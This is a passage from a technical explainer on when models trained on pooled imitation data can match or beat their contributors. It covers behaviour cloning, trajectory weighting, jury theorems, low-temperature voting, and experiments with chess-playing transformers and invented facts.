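Syed and colleagues prove the result to simplify "mixed" policies, which pick one of several policies at the start of a run and follow it to the end. They show that a single policy that depends only on the current state can achieve the same return. For the main step of the proof, they cite an equivalent result in Feinberg and Schwartz (2002).

A more general theorem covers policies that use their whole history. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits it to Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre in 1996 and to Feinberg and Rothblum in 2012. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) wrote in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that they knew of no formal proof, although those earlier works cover the discounted case. Their proof also covers tasks without discounting. Ghugare and colleagues later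 applied the idea to cloning from several demonstrators. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) use it the same way in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*.

The undiscounted case applies to most cloned policies, because ordinary training counts every recorded step equally. The average-return result holds in this case as long as runs have a finite average length. If the return discounts later rewards, an exact match requires discounting later training steps in the same way. If a time limit cuts runs short, as in robomimic, the state also has to include the time elapsed.

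### What the average covers

The average weights each group by its share of the demonstrations, which can differ a lot from its share of the training steps. If a dataset had equal numbers of "better" and "worse" demonstrations of Square, the "worse" ones would supply about 66% of the training steps because they last almost twice as long. The cloned policy's success rate should still be the simple average of the two groups' rates, because the slower operators' extra steps come from states where they spend extra time, and the cloned policy spends time in those states too.

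The cloned policy has to match the demonstrator only on average. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. For example, a robot might be shown stirring a mixture exactly four times. If the state doesn't include the number of stirs so far, four-fifths of the recorded actions are "stir" and one-fifth are "stop", so the cloned policy stops with probability 0.2 at every step. It still stirs four times on average, but it stirs exactly four times in only about 8% of runs. If the reward is 1 for exactly four stirs and 0 otherwise, the demonstrator's average return is 1 and the clone's is about 0.08. The average-return result does not apply here because the reward depends on the number of stirs, which the state leaves out.

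Including the full history in the state would fix the stirring robot, but it would not let a cloned policy beat the demonstrators' average return, because the proof holds for any description of the state that determines the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. A policy that recognises which demonstrator it is imitating may follow that demonstrator for the whole run. Its average return is then the same as that of a policy that switches between demonstrators, but the spread of returns is different.

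The demonstrators also need to have been doing the same task. Lawson and colleagues study policies that receive a goal along with the current state and are trained only on goals reached later in the same recording. Such a policy can do well on those goals and still fail when the start comes from one recording and the goal from another, even if the pooled data cover the whole route between them.

Real training uses a limited number of recordings. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) restates a guarantee that limits how far a clone can fall short of a single demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state. This limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recordings. The guarantee does not cover a pool of demonstrators who disagree. A clone of such a pool will probably also fall somewhat short of the average return, because it can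 drift into unrecorded states. Measuring how much robots lose from pooling in practice requires experiments.

### Changing the weights on recordings

If the recordings have scores, giving more weight to the good ones can raise the average. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) rescales the returns to run from 0 to 1, then gives each recording a weight proportional to exp(G/α), where G is its rescaled return. A smaller α favours the best recordings more strongly.

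Suppose 90% of the recordings come from a novice who always earns a return of 0, and 10% come from a skilled demonstrator who always earns 1. Ordinary cloning gives an average return of 0.1. With α = 0.5, the skilled recordings make up 45% of the total weight, so the average return is 0.45. With α = 0.1, the average return is above 0.999.

This method can beat every demonstrator. If an operator succeeds in 60% of attempts, and the same actions always have the same results, cloning only the successful recordings gives a policy that succeeds every time. This is consistent with the proof, because each recording now counts as a separate expert, and the best of these is better than the operator's average. But the method needs scores, which a pooled dataset may not have.

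Chance can make the scores misleading. Suppose a safe action always earns 0.5, and a gamble earns 1 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. Every recording with a return of 1 is a gamble, so training on only the best recordings produces a policy that always gambles and earns 0.3 on average. Hong and colleagues prove their results for environments without this kind of chance. If only the starting state is random, they subtract the expected return from that state, so that a lucky start does not count as skill. They tested both versions on 62 standard datasets. The methods helped considerably on mixed datasets with few rewarding recordings and did at least about as well as ordinary sampling on more even ones. They also often helped in environments with random outcomes, where the proof does not apply.

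### When every expert labels every state

A dataset builder could instead collect a set of states and ask every expert what to do in each one. Each expert's weight is then the same in every state, even in states that some experts would never have reached. Proposition 1 still applies to each action separately, but the return over a whole run is no longer an average of the experts' returns.

Li and Zhang distinguish two ways to combine policies. A *first-step mixture* picks one expert at the start of a run and follows that expert throughout, while *each-step mixing* picks again at every step. Cloning pooled recordings gives the same average return as a first-step mixture, but if every expert labels every state, cloning those labels produces each-step mixing.

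On the road with ten bends, the reckless driver now supplies half the labels at every bend and would go off the road at each one. The cloned policy has a 0.5 probability of getting past each bend, so it gets past only about one bend on average, compared with five when it learns from recordings. Even if the reckless driver supplies only a tenth of the data, the average return is 9 with recordings but only about 5.9 with labels at every bend.

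The policy in that example still does better than the reckless driver, but a mixed policy can also do worse than every expert it combines. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a two-step example in which both experts are perfect. Suppose two guides lead walkers to a mountain hut. They first choose between a ridge path and a valley path, and each path later has a fork with one correct turn. Reaching the hut earns 1 and getting lost earns 0. The first guide takes the ridge and the second takes the valley. Each knows the correct turn on their own path but would take the wrong turn on the other, so both always reach the hut. A policy that gives the guides equal weight in every state takes each path half the time. At either fork, one guide's choice is right and the other's is wrong, so the policy gets lost half the time and its return is 1/2.

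Mixing can also help. Suppose each guide takes the same path as before but now knows the correct turn only on the other path. The first takes the ridge, the second takes the valley, and both always make the wrong turn, get lost and earn 0. The equal mixture still takes each path half the time, and at either fork it turns correctly half the time because one of the guides knows the way. Its return is again 1/2, which is now better than either guide's.

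| | First guide | Second guide | Cloned from recordings | Cloned from labels in every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows the fork on their own path | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each knows the fork on the other path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Cloning from recordings gives the guides' average reward in both cases because each fork appears only in the recordings of the guide who went there. When both guides label every state, half the advice at each fork comes from the guide who took the other path, and that advice is wrong in the first case and right in the second.

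If the first guide has weight w in every state, the mixture's return is w² + (1 − w)² in the first case and 2w(1 − w) in the second. At w = 0.9, these are 0.82 and 0.18. In the first case, the harm from mixing can grow quickly with the length of the task. If the walk had ten such stages in a row, each guide would still always reach the hut, but the equal mixture would reach it less than once in a thousand attempts.

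The squares appear because the probability of a route is the product of its steps' probabilities, and the weights enter at each step. Grand-Clément shows that such products make the return non-linear in the policy, although it is linear in the occupancy measure. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also notes that mixing policies within each state does not generally mix their returns in the same proportions.

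This also makes it harder to choose good weights. *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the return from mixing a fixed set of policies can be non-concave in the weights, so a method that improves the weights gradually may get stuck short of the best mixture. According to *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in MDPs*, a learner that can only combine given policies may need to randomise to perform best, whereas an unrestricted learner never does. In the example of the guides who know only each other's forks, following either guide always fails and equal weights are the best constant weights, but a policy free to choose its own action at each fork would always reach the hut.

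These examples limit what Proposition 1 implies about chess. The proposition covers single moves in a fixed set of positions, but a chess rating depends on whole games, in which a player's earlier moves affect later positions. If the weight on each player's choices were the same in every position, a model sampling at temperature 1 could in principle win more games than any of the players. The average-return result rules this out for an ideal model trained on complete games, but only if all the players faced the same opponents. Online players usually meet opponents of similar strength, so a beginner and a master may both win about half their games. The average of their results would then not predict how the model would do against a given opponent.

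## When does giving the most likely answer beat every expert?

A model that always gives its most likely answer beats every expert in its data if the right answer is the most common label on enough inputs. Choosing the most common label amounts to a vote among the experts. The vote can be right every time if the experts err at random, but it may do worse than the best expert if each one keeps making the same mistakes.

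### How a low temperature produces a vote

The pooled predictor's most likely answer is the one with the most labels, even if that is fewer than half of them. Near temperature 0, the model almost always gives this answer.

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1/T. Suppose annotators A, B and C supply equal numbers of labels and make only random errors, so that the right answer has a probability of 0.767 on every question, or odds of about 3.3 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds rise to 10.8 to 1 and the probability to 0.915. Any temperature below about 0.54 is enough to beat A's accuracy of 0.9. The temperature must be lower when the right answer has only a narrow lead. If 52% of the labels on a question are right and 48% wrong, a model gives the right answer only 69% of the time at temperature 0.1, but more than 99.9% of the time at 0.01.

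Zhang and colleagues use a different formula in their proofs. They apply the softmax function directly to the probabilities q_y:

$$\text{softmax}(q;\tau)_y = \frac{\exp(q_y/\tau)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(q_{y'}/\tau)}$$

Deployed models instead apply the temperature to logits, the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities, which has the same effect as raising the probabilities to the power 1/T. With A, B and C, the formula in the proofs gives the right answer a probability of 0.63 at τ = 1 instead of 0.767, and the model beats A only when τ is below about 0.24. But a more probable answer always has a higher logit, so both formulas select the same answer as the temperature approaches 0, and the propositions below depend only on that limit.

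### The general condition

Proposition 2 of the paper concerns the predictor f̂_max, which always gives the most likely answer and chooses at random if several tie. It beats the best expert,

$$R(\hat f_{\max}) > \max_i R(f_i),$$

if and only if there is some temperature between 0 and 1 such that the model beats the best expert at that temperature and at every lower one. A model therefore doesn't have to run at exactly 0 to get the benefit of the vote.

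The proof starts with a single input, where an answer scoring Δ below the top answer has exp(−Δ/τ) times the top answer's probability. This factor goes to 0 as τ does, so in the limit only the top answer remains, or an equal split between tied top answers. The expected reward is a sum of probabilities times rewards, so it approaches the reward of f̂_max on each input. If rewards are bounded, the average over test inputs also approaches that of f̂_max. If this limit is above the best expert's reward, so are the rewards at all low enough temperatures. The other direction is immediate because the range of temperatures includes 0.

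This reduces the problem to checking whether the vote beats the best expert. Zhang and colleagues give two cases in which it always does.

### One noisy expert

Proposition 3 needs only one expert, who picks one of the |Y| possible answers at random with probability ρ and otherwise gives the best one. Suppose there are four options and ρ is 0.8. The right answer has a probability of 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4, and each wrong answer has 0.2. The expert is therefore right 40% of the time, but the most likely answer is always right. In general, if there is a single best answer, its probability is 1 − ρ higher than that of any other, so it is the most likely answer unless the expert always guesses.

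One person is enough here, because the model effectively takes a vote among the answers that person gives on different occasions. Cunningham mentions this effect as the "crowd within".

The proof assumes that mistakes are spread evenly. If a radiologist overlooks a certain faint nodule on six viewings out of ten, "no nodule" is the most likely reading of that scan, and a low temperature reduces the chance of being right from 40% to 0%. *The Power of Teams that Disagree*, by Marcolino, Xu and colleagues, proves a matching result: when copies of one program vote on what to do, adding copies improves the vote in the long run only if the best action is the program's most likely choice.

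### Experts who each know part of the subject

In Proposition 4, the inputs fall into k separate parts. Each expert always gives a best answer in one part and guesses at random in the others, and every expert labels inputs from all the parts. With five experts and four options, the right answer gets all of one expert's labels and a quarter of everyone else's, so its probability is 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.4. Each wrong answer has a probability of 0.2, because the guesses are spread evenly over the options. If the parts are equally common, each expert scores 40%, while giving the most likely answer scores 100%.

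The proof uses the same calculation with general numbers and shows that a single best answer leads every other by 1/k. The test inputs must come from at least two parts. Otherwise, the specialist for the only part tested would already be perfect, and the model could only match it.

A lead of 1/k can be very small. With 100 specialists and four options, the right answer has a probability of 0.2575 and each wrong one 0.2475. At temperature 0.1, the model would give the right answer only 33% of the time. The lead over any one wrong answer would reach two standard errors only after about 20,000 labels on a question, or on questions similar enough for the model to combine.

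### Random and fixed errors

If A, B and C make random errors, the right answer is the most common label on every question, so the vote scores 100% given enough data. Pooling isn't necessary, since a model trained only on C, who is right 60% of the time on each question, would also eventually score 100%. With 11 labels per question, each from a randomly chosen annotator, the vote is right 97.5% of the time, and more labels bring it closer to 100%.

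If the three annotators' errors are fixed and their shares are equal, the right answer's probability on a question is 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on how many of them know it. If their errors are also independent, giving the most likely answer scores 87.6%, by the same arithmetic as for majority-vote labels. This is better than the 76.7% from sampling but worse than A's 90%. It beats sampling because the gain from always being right on the 44.4% of questions that exactly two annotators know outweighs the loss from always being wrong on the 11.6% that exactly one knows.

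The shortfall comes from questions on which B and C outvote A. They correct A on 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.8% of questions and wrongly overrule A on 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 7.2%. For three independent annotators, the vote beats the best one exactly when the product of the other two's odds of being right exceeds the best one's odds. B's odds are 4 to 1 and C's are 1.5 to 1, so their product is 6, which is less than A's 9. C would have to be right slightly more than 69% of the time for the vote to beat A.

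Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give similar examples. For three people who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best policy is to let the third decide alone. If the first improves to 65%, the best policy is a simple majority vote, which is right about 72% of the time. In a group of five, with two people at 90% and three at 60%, a majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, so either of the two stronger members would do better alone. Giving the stronger members more weight can do better still, but this requires knowing who they are.

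Training on pooled labels weights each annotator's vote by how many labels they contributed. The table uses the same three splits as before, with independent errors.

| Shares of A, B and C | Sampling at temperature 1 | Most likely answer, random errors | Most likely answer, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 76.7% | 100% | 87.6% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 69% | 100% | 60% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 84% | 100% | 90% |

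With fixed errors, anyone who supplies more than half the labels on every question wins every vote. In the second row that person is C, and lowering the temperature makes the model worse, from 69% to 60%. In the third row it is A, the best annotator, and the model ends up giving the same answers as A.

Real experts make both systematic and random errors. *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*, by Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues, models this for programs that play the board game Go. Each program has a fixed, biased ranking of the moves in a position, and a random search adds fresh noise to each vote. Jiang and colleagues prove that a team of copies of one program, even the strongest, keeps choosing inferior moves in some fixed fraction of positions, however many copies vote, because the copies share the same biases and only the noise averages out. Under mild assumptions, a large enough team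 of different programs chooses the best move in almost every position, because their biases average out too.

Asking annotators to label some questions twice gives a rough idea of whether their errors are random or fixed. A will repeat a mistake every time if A's errors are fixed, but only 10% of the time if they are random. The repeat sessions with X-ray readers described earlier produce this kind of data.

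Zhang and colleagues also ran a small simulation with fixed errors. Five experts each used a slightly wrong version of the true rule to sort points in a 100-dimensional space into ten classes. The training set had 10,000 points, each labeled by one randomly chosen expert. A linear model trained on these labels beat the best expert when the experts' rules differed enough and the temperature was low. Since each point had only one label, the model must have combined the labels of different points.

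### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of such votes goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group that votes between two options, one of them correct. Each member is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. Under these premises, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

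Suppose two more people join a majority vote in which each member is right with probability p. They can change the result only if the existing vote was decided by one and they both vote for the losing side. The chance that they correct a wrong decision and the chance that they overturn a right one are in the ratio p to 1 − p, so they help when p is above one half and hurt when it is below.

When errors are fixed, the voters are the annotators and p is their accuracy over many questions, so improving the vote requires more annotators. When errors are random, each label counts as a new voter, so more labels from the same annotators are enough to improve the vote.

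Three annotators who are each right 80% of the time are right 89.6% of the time by majority vote. Weaker annotators can match this if there are enough of them. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that when each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 75.3% of the time, a majority of 51 is right 92.6% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 97.9% of the time. So 51 annotators no better than C would beat A, if their errors were independent. But accuracy rises slowly with group size when voters barely beat chance. If each is right 51% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right only 73.7% of the time.

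The theorem also implies that if each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each voter is right 40% of the time on questions with two answers, a majority vote of 101 of them is right only about 2% of the time. For voters of unequal skill, *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports that the majority in a very large group is almost certain to be right if average accuracy is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below. This does not always hold in small groups. A perfect voter and two who are right 28% of the time have an average accuracy of 52%, but their majority is right only 48.2% of the time.

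Adding an annotator who beats chance can therefore still make the majority vote less accurate. Adding two annotators at 70% to the three at 80% raises the vote's accuracy from 89.6% to 90.8%, but adding two at 60% lowers it to 86.9%. Grofman and colleagues include a theorem on when adding less accurate voters helps, called "Stupidity Can Sometimes Be Offset by Numbers".

Independence is the least realistic assumption because, as *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* points out, people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions.

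### Why many possible answers help

When there are many options, the right answer can win with far less than half the votes, because the wrong votes can be split among several answers. With only two options, everyone who is wrong picks the same answer.

List and Goodin extend Condorcet's jury theorem to votes among more than two options. Their result only requires each voter to be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. Suppose 101 voters choose among five options, and each picks the right one with probability 0.35 and the wrong ones with probabilities 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The right option then gets more votes than any other 97.4% of the time. If the same voters were right 35% of the time on a yes/no question, their majority would be right only about 0.1% of the time.

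The right answer's lead over the most popular wrong answer matters more to a group's accuracy than how often each voter is right. In List and Goodin's table, 101 voters who each pick the right option with probability 0.4 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25 choose correctly as a group 69.2% of the time. With three wrong options at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the group is right 87.3% of the time, although each voter is still right with probability 0.4.

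Marcolino and colleagues give an example with three voters, one who is right 60% of the time and two who are right 55% of the time. With two options, the group's vote is right 59.9% of the time, slightly less often than the best voter alone. When a third option takes some of the two weaker voters' wrong votes, the group is right 65.7% of the time, although each voter is only as accurate as before. The group improves because two wrong voters can now choose different options. If the third voter is right, the vote is then a three-way tie, which the right answer wins a third of the time.

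The same thing would let the vote among A, B and C beat A. If their errors are fixed and independent but no two of them ever give the same wrong answer, the vote is right on the 87.6% of questions that at least two of them know and, with ties broken at random, on a third of the 11.6% that only one of them knows. The total is 91.5%. In a trained model, slightly unequal shares of the labels would break the ties. If A supplies 34% of the labels and the others 33% each, every tie goes to A and the score rises to 94.8%. If C has the slightly larger share instead, the score is only 88.8%.

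Voting can succeed when every expert's most frequent answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who lean towards opposite mistakes. For example, one might choose "left" 55% of the time and "straight on" 45%, and the other "right" 55% of the time and "straight on" 45%. If "straight on" is correct, each expert is wrong 55% of the time, and a low-temperature model trained on either one alone would always be wrong. In the pooled data, "straight on" wins with 45% of the labels, while "left" and "right" have 27.5% each.

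Correct votes can also be split among several possible answers. If 30% of labels are "pneumonia", 25% are "lung infection" and 45% are "normal", the most likely answer is "normal", although most annotators saw an infection.

A similar problem arises when a model writes its answer in pieces, because the temperature then applies to each piece separately. Suppose 40% of people say that the deepest lake is "Baikal", which is right, 35% say "Lake Tanganyika" and 25% say "Lake Superior". A model that always picks the most likely next word starts with "Lake", because 60% of the answers begin that way, and then writes "Tanganyika". The propositions treat each answer as a single unit, but the chess models in the same paper write their moves one character at a time.

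### When the vote makes matters worse

On a question with two possible answers, a low temperature helps when more than half the labels are correct and hurts when fewer than half are. The total effect depends on the number of questions of each kind, which average accuracy may not show.

Suppose every annotator makes random errors and is right 90% of the time on half the questions, but only 49% of the time on the other half, where the wrong answer looks slightly more plausible. Each annotator's average is 69.5%, which is above chance. With unlimited labels, the majority vote gets all of the first half right and all of the second half wrong, so it scores 50%, worse than any annotator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as a group of equally competent voters grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which they tend to be right, plus half the share on which they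 are at chance.

In this example, a model at a moderate temperature of 0.3 is almost always right on the easy half of the questions and right 46.7% of the time on the other half, for a total of 73.3%. It beats every annotator, while a model at temperature 0 is less accurate than all of them. This is consistent with Proposition 2, which concerns models that keep beating the best expert as the temperature falls to 0. Testing several temperatures is worthwhile if some questions have known answers.

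In sequential tasks, the vote takes place in every state the model reaches. Suppose the careful driver supplies 60% of the recordings on the road with ten bends. A cloned policy that samples at temperature 1 gets past six bends on average. One that always takes the most likely action gets past all ten, because the careful driver's action is the most common at the first bend and the only one recorded after it. If the reckless driver supplies the 60%, switching from sampling to the most likely action reduces the average from four bends to none.

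### What a low temperature costs

Lowering the temperature reduces variety even when all the common answers are good. If three equally good replies have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, then at temperature 0.1 the probabilities become about 0.79, 0.21 and 0.01. Near 0, everyone gets the first reply. The reward as defined here doesn't measure this loss, since it scores one answer at a time.

Variety affects the reward when someone can draw several answers and check them, for example by running a piece of code. If the right answer to a problem has 20% of the labels and one wrong answer has more, ten samples at temperature 1 include the right answer about 89% of the time, while ten samples at a temperature near 0 all give the same wrong answer.

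A vote also discards what only the best expert knows. With fixed, independent errors, A is the only expert who answers correctly on 7.2% of the yes/no questions, and an equal vote gets all of those wrong. Under Cunningham's highest standard, which takes the best human on each question, the group would get credit for all of them. He argues that removing noise can take a model past the best single human, but not past this standard. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their result gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

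When few experts know the right answer, whether it is still the most common label depends on how the others err. Suppose one contributor in 100 knows the answer to a question, and all of them label it equally often. If the other 99 pick at random from 1,000 wrong answers each time, each wrong answer gets about 0.1% of the labels and the right one wins with 1%. But if each of the 99 picks one wrong answer at random and always gives it, at least two of them will almost certainly pick the same one, which will then beat the right answer with at least 2% of the labels.

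## What have experiments with chess and invented facts shown?

Models trained on pooled data have beaten every contributor in experiments where the contributors made many different mistakes. A chess model trained on players rated no higher than 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500. A language model trained on 100 sources, each of which was wrong about 80% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Both models needed a low sampling temperature to beat their contributors. In a separate experiment, a model could sometimes combine facts from different sources to answer questions that no single source could, which is not possible by taking a vote among the sources.

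### Chess models trained on weaker players

Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained three transformers, called ChessFormers, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model has about 50 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and predicts the text record of a game. It is never given the rules or a picture of the board, so it has to infer from the earlier moves where the pieces are and which moves are legal.

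Lichess uses a rating system called Glicko-2, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 450 points above should score about 93%. To rate a ChessFormer, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three settings of the chess engine Stockfish. Using the same opponents for every model avoids the problem that online players mostly meet others of similar strength.

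At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, although Zhang and colleagues elsewhere give ChessFormer 1000 a rating nearer 1450. A player rated 1000 should score about 4% against the weakest of the three Stockfish settings, and a player rated 1450 about 36%. The two models exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures, which is consistent with the propositions about the most likely answer. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap.

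Most chess positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data, so any vote must be among players who faced similar positions. Zhang and colleagues mapped the model's internal activations and found that positions with similar winning chances often lie close together. This suggests that the model groups related positions but doesn't show that it pools the players' choices across them.

### Where the improvement comes from

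The researchers also measured the quality of individual moves. They took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For every move in these games, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each one.

| Temperature | Stockfish's best move | One of its top three | One of its top five | Average chance of winning |
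|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 37.80% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% | 38.79% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% | 39.95% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was small in most positions but large in a few, exceeding 5 percentage points in some. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every move but one loses a lot of material. At temperature 1 the model sometimes plays a losing move, but as the temperature falls it settles on the right one. Such moments often decide amateur games, so avoiding a few blunders could plausibly raise a rating by hundreds of points.

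This comparison is in some ways better evidence than the ratings. It uses the same model in the same positions, so it doesn't depend on a method for converting results into ratings. Stockfish's evaluations are also a reasonable standard, since Stockfish is far stronger than these players and wasn't used in the training.

The table also shows that ChessFormer 1000 plays the best move 29.6% of the time. An ideal vote would play it every time if it were always the players' most common choice. Many positions have several moves that are about equally good, so this figure exaggerates how far the model falls short. Even so, weak players presumably share many mistakes, and lowering the temperature cannot remove those.

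The experiment also does not show whether the errors that cancel out are random or fixed, since both kinds would produce the pattern in the table. Training a model on many games by a single weak player would help distinguish them, because only random errors would then cancel out.

### Why ChessFormer 1500 fell short

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes more random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 is not just an error-prone version of one rated 2000. If so, players rated 1500 lack knowledge that averaging cannot supply.

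They tested part of this idea by measuring how much players' choices vary, using normalised entropy. This is 0 if everyone plays the same move in a position and 1 if every legal move is equally common. They sampled a million games from each dataset and used only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left about 2,700 to 3,200 positions per dataset. Average entropy fell as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

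This fits their explanation but supports it only weakly. Positions that occur more than 100 times are mostly from the opening, with some from endgames, whereas many decisive blunders happen in the middle of the game. Entropy also doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences of taste. If half the players open with the king's pawn and half with the queen's pawn, entropy is high even though everyone has played well. A vote depends on whether the best move is more popular than each of the others, which entropy doesn't measure.

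Alternatively, the limit may lie in the model. Both successful ChessFormers reached a rating of about 1500, which might be close to the most a small model can achieve without seeing the board. Training a larger model on the same games would test this.

### Ratings and illegal moves

A ChessFormer's rating depends on the ratings of its Stockfish opponents, so any error in their ratings also affects its rating. Zhang and colleagues rated the Stockfish settings by having them play several hundred games on Lichess against Maia bots, programs trained to imitate human players of particular strengths. The estimated ratings were 1552 for level 1, 1842 for level 3 and 2142 for level 5, with margins of error of about 45 to 59 points.

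*Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) cites official Stockfish estimates of about 1468 for level 1 and 2204 for level 5. These are on a different scale and vary with hardware and time limits, so neither set is simply correct. The two sets differ by 84 points at level 1. An error of that size would hardly matter for ChessFormer 1000, which beat its cap by at least 450 points, but it would remove about 40% of ChessFormer 1300's lead of roughly 200 points.

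Stockfish also doesn't play like a weak human at these settings. It analyses the position well but is programmed to sometimes choose a worse move. A model could do better or worse against it than against people with the same rating. Frisoni and colleagues consider games against people on a live site the gold standard, though these are slow to collect and the volunteers may be unrepresentative. Of the 13 papers on chess language models they reviewed, only five estimated a rating, and no two used the same method.

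Illegal moves complicate the ratings too. A ChessFormer gets five attempts at each move and loses the game if none is legal. At temperature 1, a model with a 10% chance of writing an illegal move on each attempt would fail all five only once in 100,000 turns. Near temperature 0, it would write the same move almost every time, so the extra attempts would hardly help. The rule therefore disadvantages low temperatures, but the models still beat their rating caps at those temperatures.

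Zhang and colleagues also found that lowering the temperature improved the accuracy of language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. But this doesn't show that the models did better than the people who wrote their training text, because nobody knows how well those people would have answered the same questions.

### Invented facts

Invented facts solve that problem because the experimenters decide exactly what each expert knows. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* describes a fictional world with about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by about 54,500 facts. The researchers copied its structure from real data and had a language model make up the names, so that no model could already have been trained on the facts. A typical fact is that someone called Glimmerhold died in a place called Galadron Abyss.

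Each simulated expert believes a partly false version of this world. At a coverage level of 0.2, an expert has a 20% chance of knowing each fact. Otherwise the expert believes a false version, with one of the two names replaced by another of the same type, such as a different place. The experts then write short paragraphs about randomly chosen entities. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million of these paragraphs and asked it to complete each true fact.

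With 100 experts at a coverage level of 0.2, the model got more than 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts, as expected from a model that reproduces the proportions in its data.

Here, an expert with a false belief repeats it in every relevant paragraph, so the model's improvement comes from different experts holding different false beliefs. The chess experiment couldn't establish that cause.

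The large number of possible answers also helps the right one win. On average, 20 of the 100 experts know a given fact and 80 do not. If the 80 wrong answers were spread evenly over 1,000 names, usually no wrong name would get more than two votes, and an ideal vote would be right almost every time. The real model is less accurate than that. It may have learned some facts imperfectly, and some relations may have few plausible answers, which would concentrate the wrong votes on fewer names.

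The experiment shows that ordinary training can carry out a vote when the data meet the conditions for one. The researchers built in those conditions, so it doesn't show that real data meet them. They chose each expert's errors independently, whereas people often share misconceptions. The paper addresses that problem in a separate experiment with specialists. They also gave all the experts in a pool the same coverage level, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when some contributors are much better than others.

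### Combining facts that no single expert knows

Another experiment in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* used questions that need two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a film received. One expert may know who wrote the film, and another may know which award that writer won. The researchers divided the facts into clusters, so that each expert knew only the facts in one cluster and held no false beliefs. They then tested a model on questions that needed facts from two clusters.

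No expert had answered any of these questions, so the model could only succeed by generalising from other inputs, not by averaging the experts' answers.

For this harder task, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and on up to 80,000 two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. These questions taught the model the format and gave it examples of how two facts combine.

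| Training method | Accuracy on questions that need two experts |
|---|---|
| Baseline without combining facts | 20% |
| All 80,000 two-step examples | 34% |
| The same, with the facts phrased in more varied ways | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate answer first | Over 60% |

The baseline accounts for shortcuts, such as answering every question about awards with the most common award, which would sometimes be right. A score of 34% is clearly above that baseline, but the model still usually failed. It knew the individual facts, since it answered questions about single facts almost perfectly, but it had trouble using two facts together.

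Writing down the intermediate answer splits the problem into two steps. The model first names the screenwriter, which one expert could have done, and then names that person's award, which another could have done. Both answers were in the data, though the sequence of steps was not.

The paper explains the ability to combine facts by a preference for simple solutions. A model could memorise the answer to each two-step question separately. Or it could store each single fact once and learn a general procedure for looking up one fact and then another. If |D| is the number of two-step questions in training, |F| the number of single facts and κ the extra cost of the procedure, the second solution is simpler when

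$$|D| > |F| + \kappa$$

|D| is 80,000 and |F| is at most about 54,500, so the general procedure is simpler unless it adds as much complexity as storing about 25,500 facts. If it is simpler, a learner that always found the simplest solution would have answered every question correctly. The real model's accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added examples, with no sudden jump. The argument gives a reason why more examples should help, but training evidently doesn't follow it closely.

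### Models of grandmasters

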